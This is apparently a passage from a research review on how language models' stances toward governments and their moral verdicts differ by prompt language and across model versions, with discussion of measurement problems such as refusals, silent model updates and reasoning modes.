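The evidence is better on stances towards governments, because researchers have repeated an older comparison on newer models. The study of state media by Waight and colleagues spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had largely retired the models in it by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore ran the analyses again, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Their website presents new results for three of the six original studies.

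The *Model Audit* repeated the comparison between Chinese and English. It put 828 questions about leaders, institutions and countries to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, as the older models had.

It is harder to say whether the gap has grown or shrunk, because the new audit measures it differently. In the main results of the original study, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, while the new audit averages the decisions of six judges. The original judges also compared a refusal with the answer in the other language, and the refusal usually lost. The new audit drops any question that a model refused in either language, which removes more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.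 Either change could alter the measured gap even if the models had stayed the same.

A small gap between languages can also be misleading, because a model may favour the same side in both. When DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable only 59 per cent of the time. Its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, describing the legal system, for example, as "fundamentally fair and just".

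To detect this, the researchers added a *Cross-Model Audit*, in which judges also compare different models' answers in the same language. Each of the 18 combinations of model and language gets a strength s, fitted so that

P(i is more favourable than j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

On China, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the odds of the average model. By this formula, judges would find its answer more favourable than an average model's in about 98 per cent of comparisons. A developer could therefore make a model consistent across languages by making it equally partisan in all of them.

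The pattern outside China also persists in newer models. The *Cross-National Audit* put about 135 questions on each of 37 countries to them, in English and in the local language, and they were again more favourable in the local language where the press is less free. Refusals are a bigger problem in this study because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5 per cent. If a model mostly refuses the most sensitive questions, its answers to the rest may give a poor picture of its stance.

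The third repeated study, *Memorization Evidence*, had models complete phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media and from ordinary Chinese web text. Newer and larger models completed more phrases from memory, and still completed the state-coordinated phrases more often than the ordinary ones. Changes in method probably explain part of the increase. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, and let them write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 64. A match anywhere in the reply counted, so longer replies had more chances to match.

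Even so, the language gap might not shrink as models improve, because better models may memorize more of their training text. In the original study, the larger models also showed a bigger gap on China.

### Successive versions and the same dilemmas

Most studies that compare successive versions of a model on personal morality don't vary the language. They are still useful because they show whether the model's answers have become more settled, and language seems to change verdicts most when answers are unsettled.

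*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The study posed each dilemma 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options. Newer models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI generally chose to follow the rule more often than older ones, and many chose to break it less than a quarter of the time. Research from 2023 had found that models' choices were much closer to an even split.

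Firmer answers alone could lower the flip rate between languages. Suppose that switching from English to Chinese doubles the odds that a model will break a rule. A model that breaks the rule 40 per cent of the time in English (odds of 2 to 3) will break it 57 per cent of the time in Chinese (4 to 3), so its usual verdict flips. A model that breaks it 20 per cent of the time in English (1 to 4) will break it 33 per cent of the time in Chinese (1 to 2), so its usual verdict stays the same. Language affects the odds equally in both models, but a researcher who counted only flipped verdicts would conclude that it had no effect on the second model.

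More decisive models aren't necessarily harder to influence. Sauter and Schirmer also rewrote the dilemmas to strengthen the case for breaking the rule, for instance by describing the victims' screams or replacing strangers with the reader's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and those that had followed the rule most firmly shifted about as much as the rest. Newer versions of Llama and DeepSeek were more sensitive to these changes than older ones, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were less sensitive. If the same held for language, newer closed models would vary less and newer open ones more, but that is a guess, because the language of the prompt, unlike a victim's suffering, isn't a moral reason to change a verdict.

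*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also found that two recent models often answered decisively, with the most common answer at one end of the scale in 63 per cent of dilemmas for GPT-5.4 and 62 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max. However, newer models tended to accept opposing views that were further from their own than those older models accepted. When the study reworded a sample of the dilemmas, the most common answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50 to 75 per cent of them, depending on the model. Small changes in wording can therefore change even recent models' answers, and translation probably can too.

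How much a model's priorities change between versions depends on the developer. *Value Portrait* (2025) found little difference between three versions of GPT-4o, although their scores on several values, such as concern for others' welfare, gradually declined and the scores on different values moved closer together. Mistral Small changed much more. Its September 2024 version scored unusually low on universalism, benevolence and self-direction, while another version did not. These figures don't measure how far a model's priorities varied between languages.

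A little evidence on abortion compares answers across both model versions and languages. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites earlier work by Walker and Timoneda, which found that GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 both gave significantly different answers when asked in Polish or Swedish. Both models are now obsolete.

Timoneda's own experiment varied the user's politics instead. Scripted users revealed their political identity in small talk, asked about abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, while the newer Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. According to Timoneda, the average position stayed flat, so a study that reported only averages would have missed the change. Timoneda also calls the newer version significantly more conservative, presumably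 referring to its different treatment of the two groups. A model's average across languages could likewise stay the same while the model became milder in Hindi and harsher in Russian.

### Why trends are hard to read

Companies can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same model name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed from the first test to the second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that moral judgements had also drifted under an unchanged name, but couldn't identify what had changed on the provider's side. It recommends that researchers who collect data at different times first repeat some of the earlier prompts. Otherwise, someone who tests a model in English in March and in Chinese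 in May could mistake an update for an effect of language.

Whether a model reasons before answering can also hide changes in what it has learned. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. The tests covered matters such as self-interest and obedience to harmful requests, so the result may not hold for moral verdicts. Still, if an older model answers immediately and a newer one reasons first, the newer one could vary less because of the reasoning and not because of what it has learned. Sauter and Schirmer avoided this problem by switching reasoning off in the newer models, though leaving it on changed their results only marginally.

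The studies of prompt language also used different questions, from classic dilemmas to Swiss referendums, so comparing their results over time would mix changes in the models with changes in the questions. Two studies that compare models with people show how much the choice of questions matters. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models' choices about self-driving cars were closer to people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different kind of moral question and found that more capable models from every major provider were further from people's answers, though its sample was small.

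Newer models are also often larger, so the effects of age and size are easy to confuse. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) measured the distance between people's choices and those of three successive versions of Google's Gemma, each with about 2 billion parameters. The distance rose with each version, from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0, whereas larger models tend to be closer to people's choices.

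### When less variation means convergence

A future model that gave the same answers in every language might just be giving its English answers everywhere. The history of OpenAI's models makes this a realistic possibility, because successive versions have had much the same default values. Tao and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), compared five GPT versions with national surveys using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges societies from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. These two dimensions explain more than 70 per cent of the differences in values between societies, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). All five versions landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later versions which nationality to adopt brought their answers closer to that nationality's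 for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's answers on divorce and abortion cluster around Western values, so the same concern applies to them. If a newer version's answers varied even less between languages, its Arabic answers could be further still from Arabic speakers' views.

More variation isn't necessarily better either. *Lessons Without Borders* (2026) asked people and models for the moral of the same stories in different languages. Most models' answers varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. Two smaller models varied more than people did, but their morals also resembled people's less, so the extra variety probably came from poor answers rather than cultural knowledge. If a newer version of either smaller model varied less, it might have become both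 more competent and more uniform.
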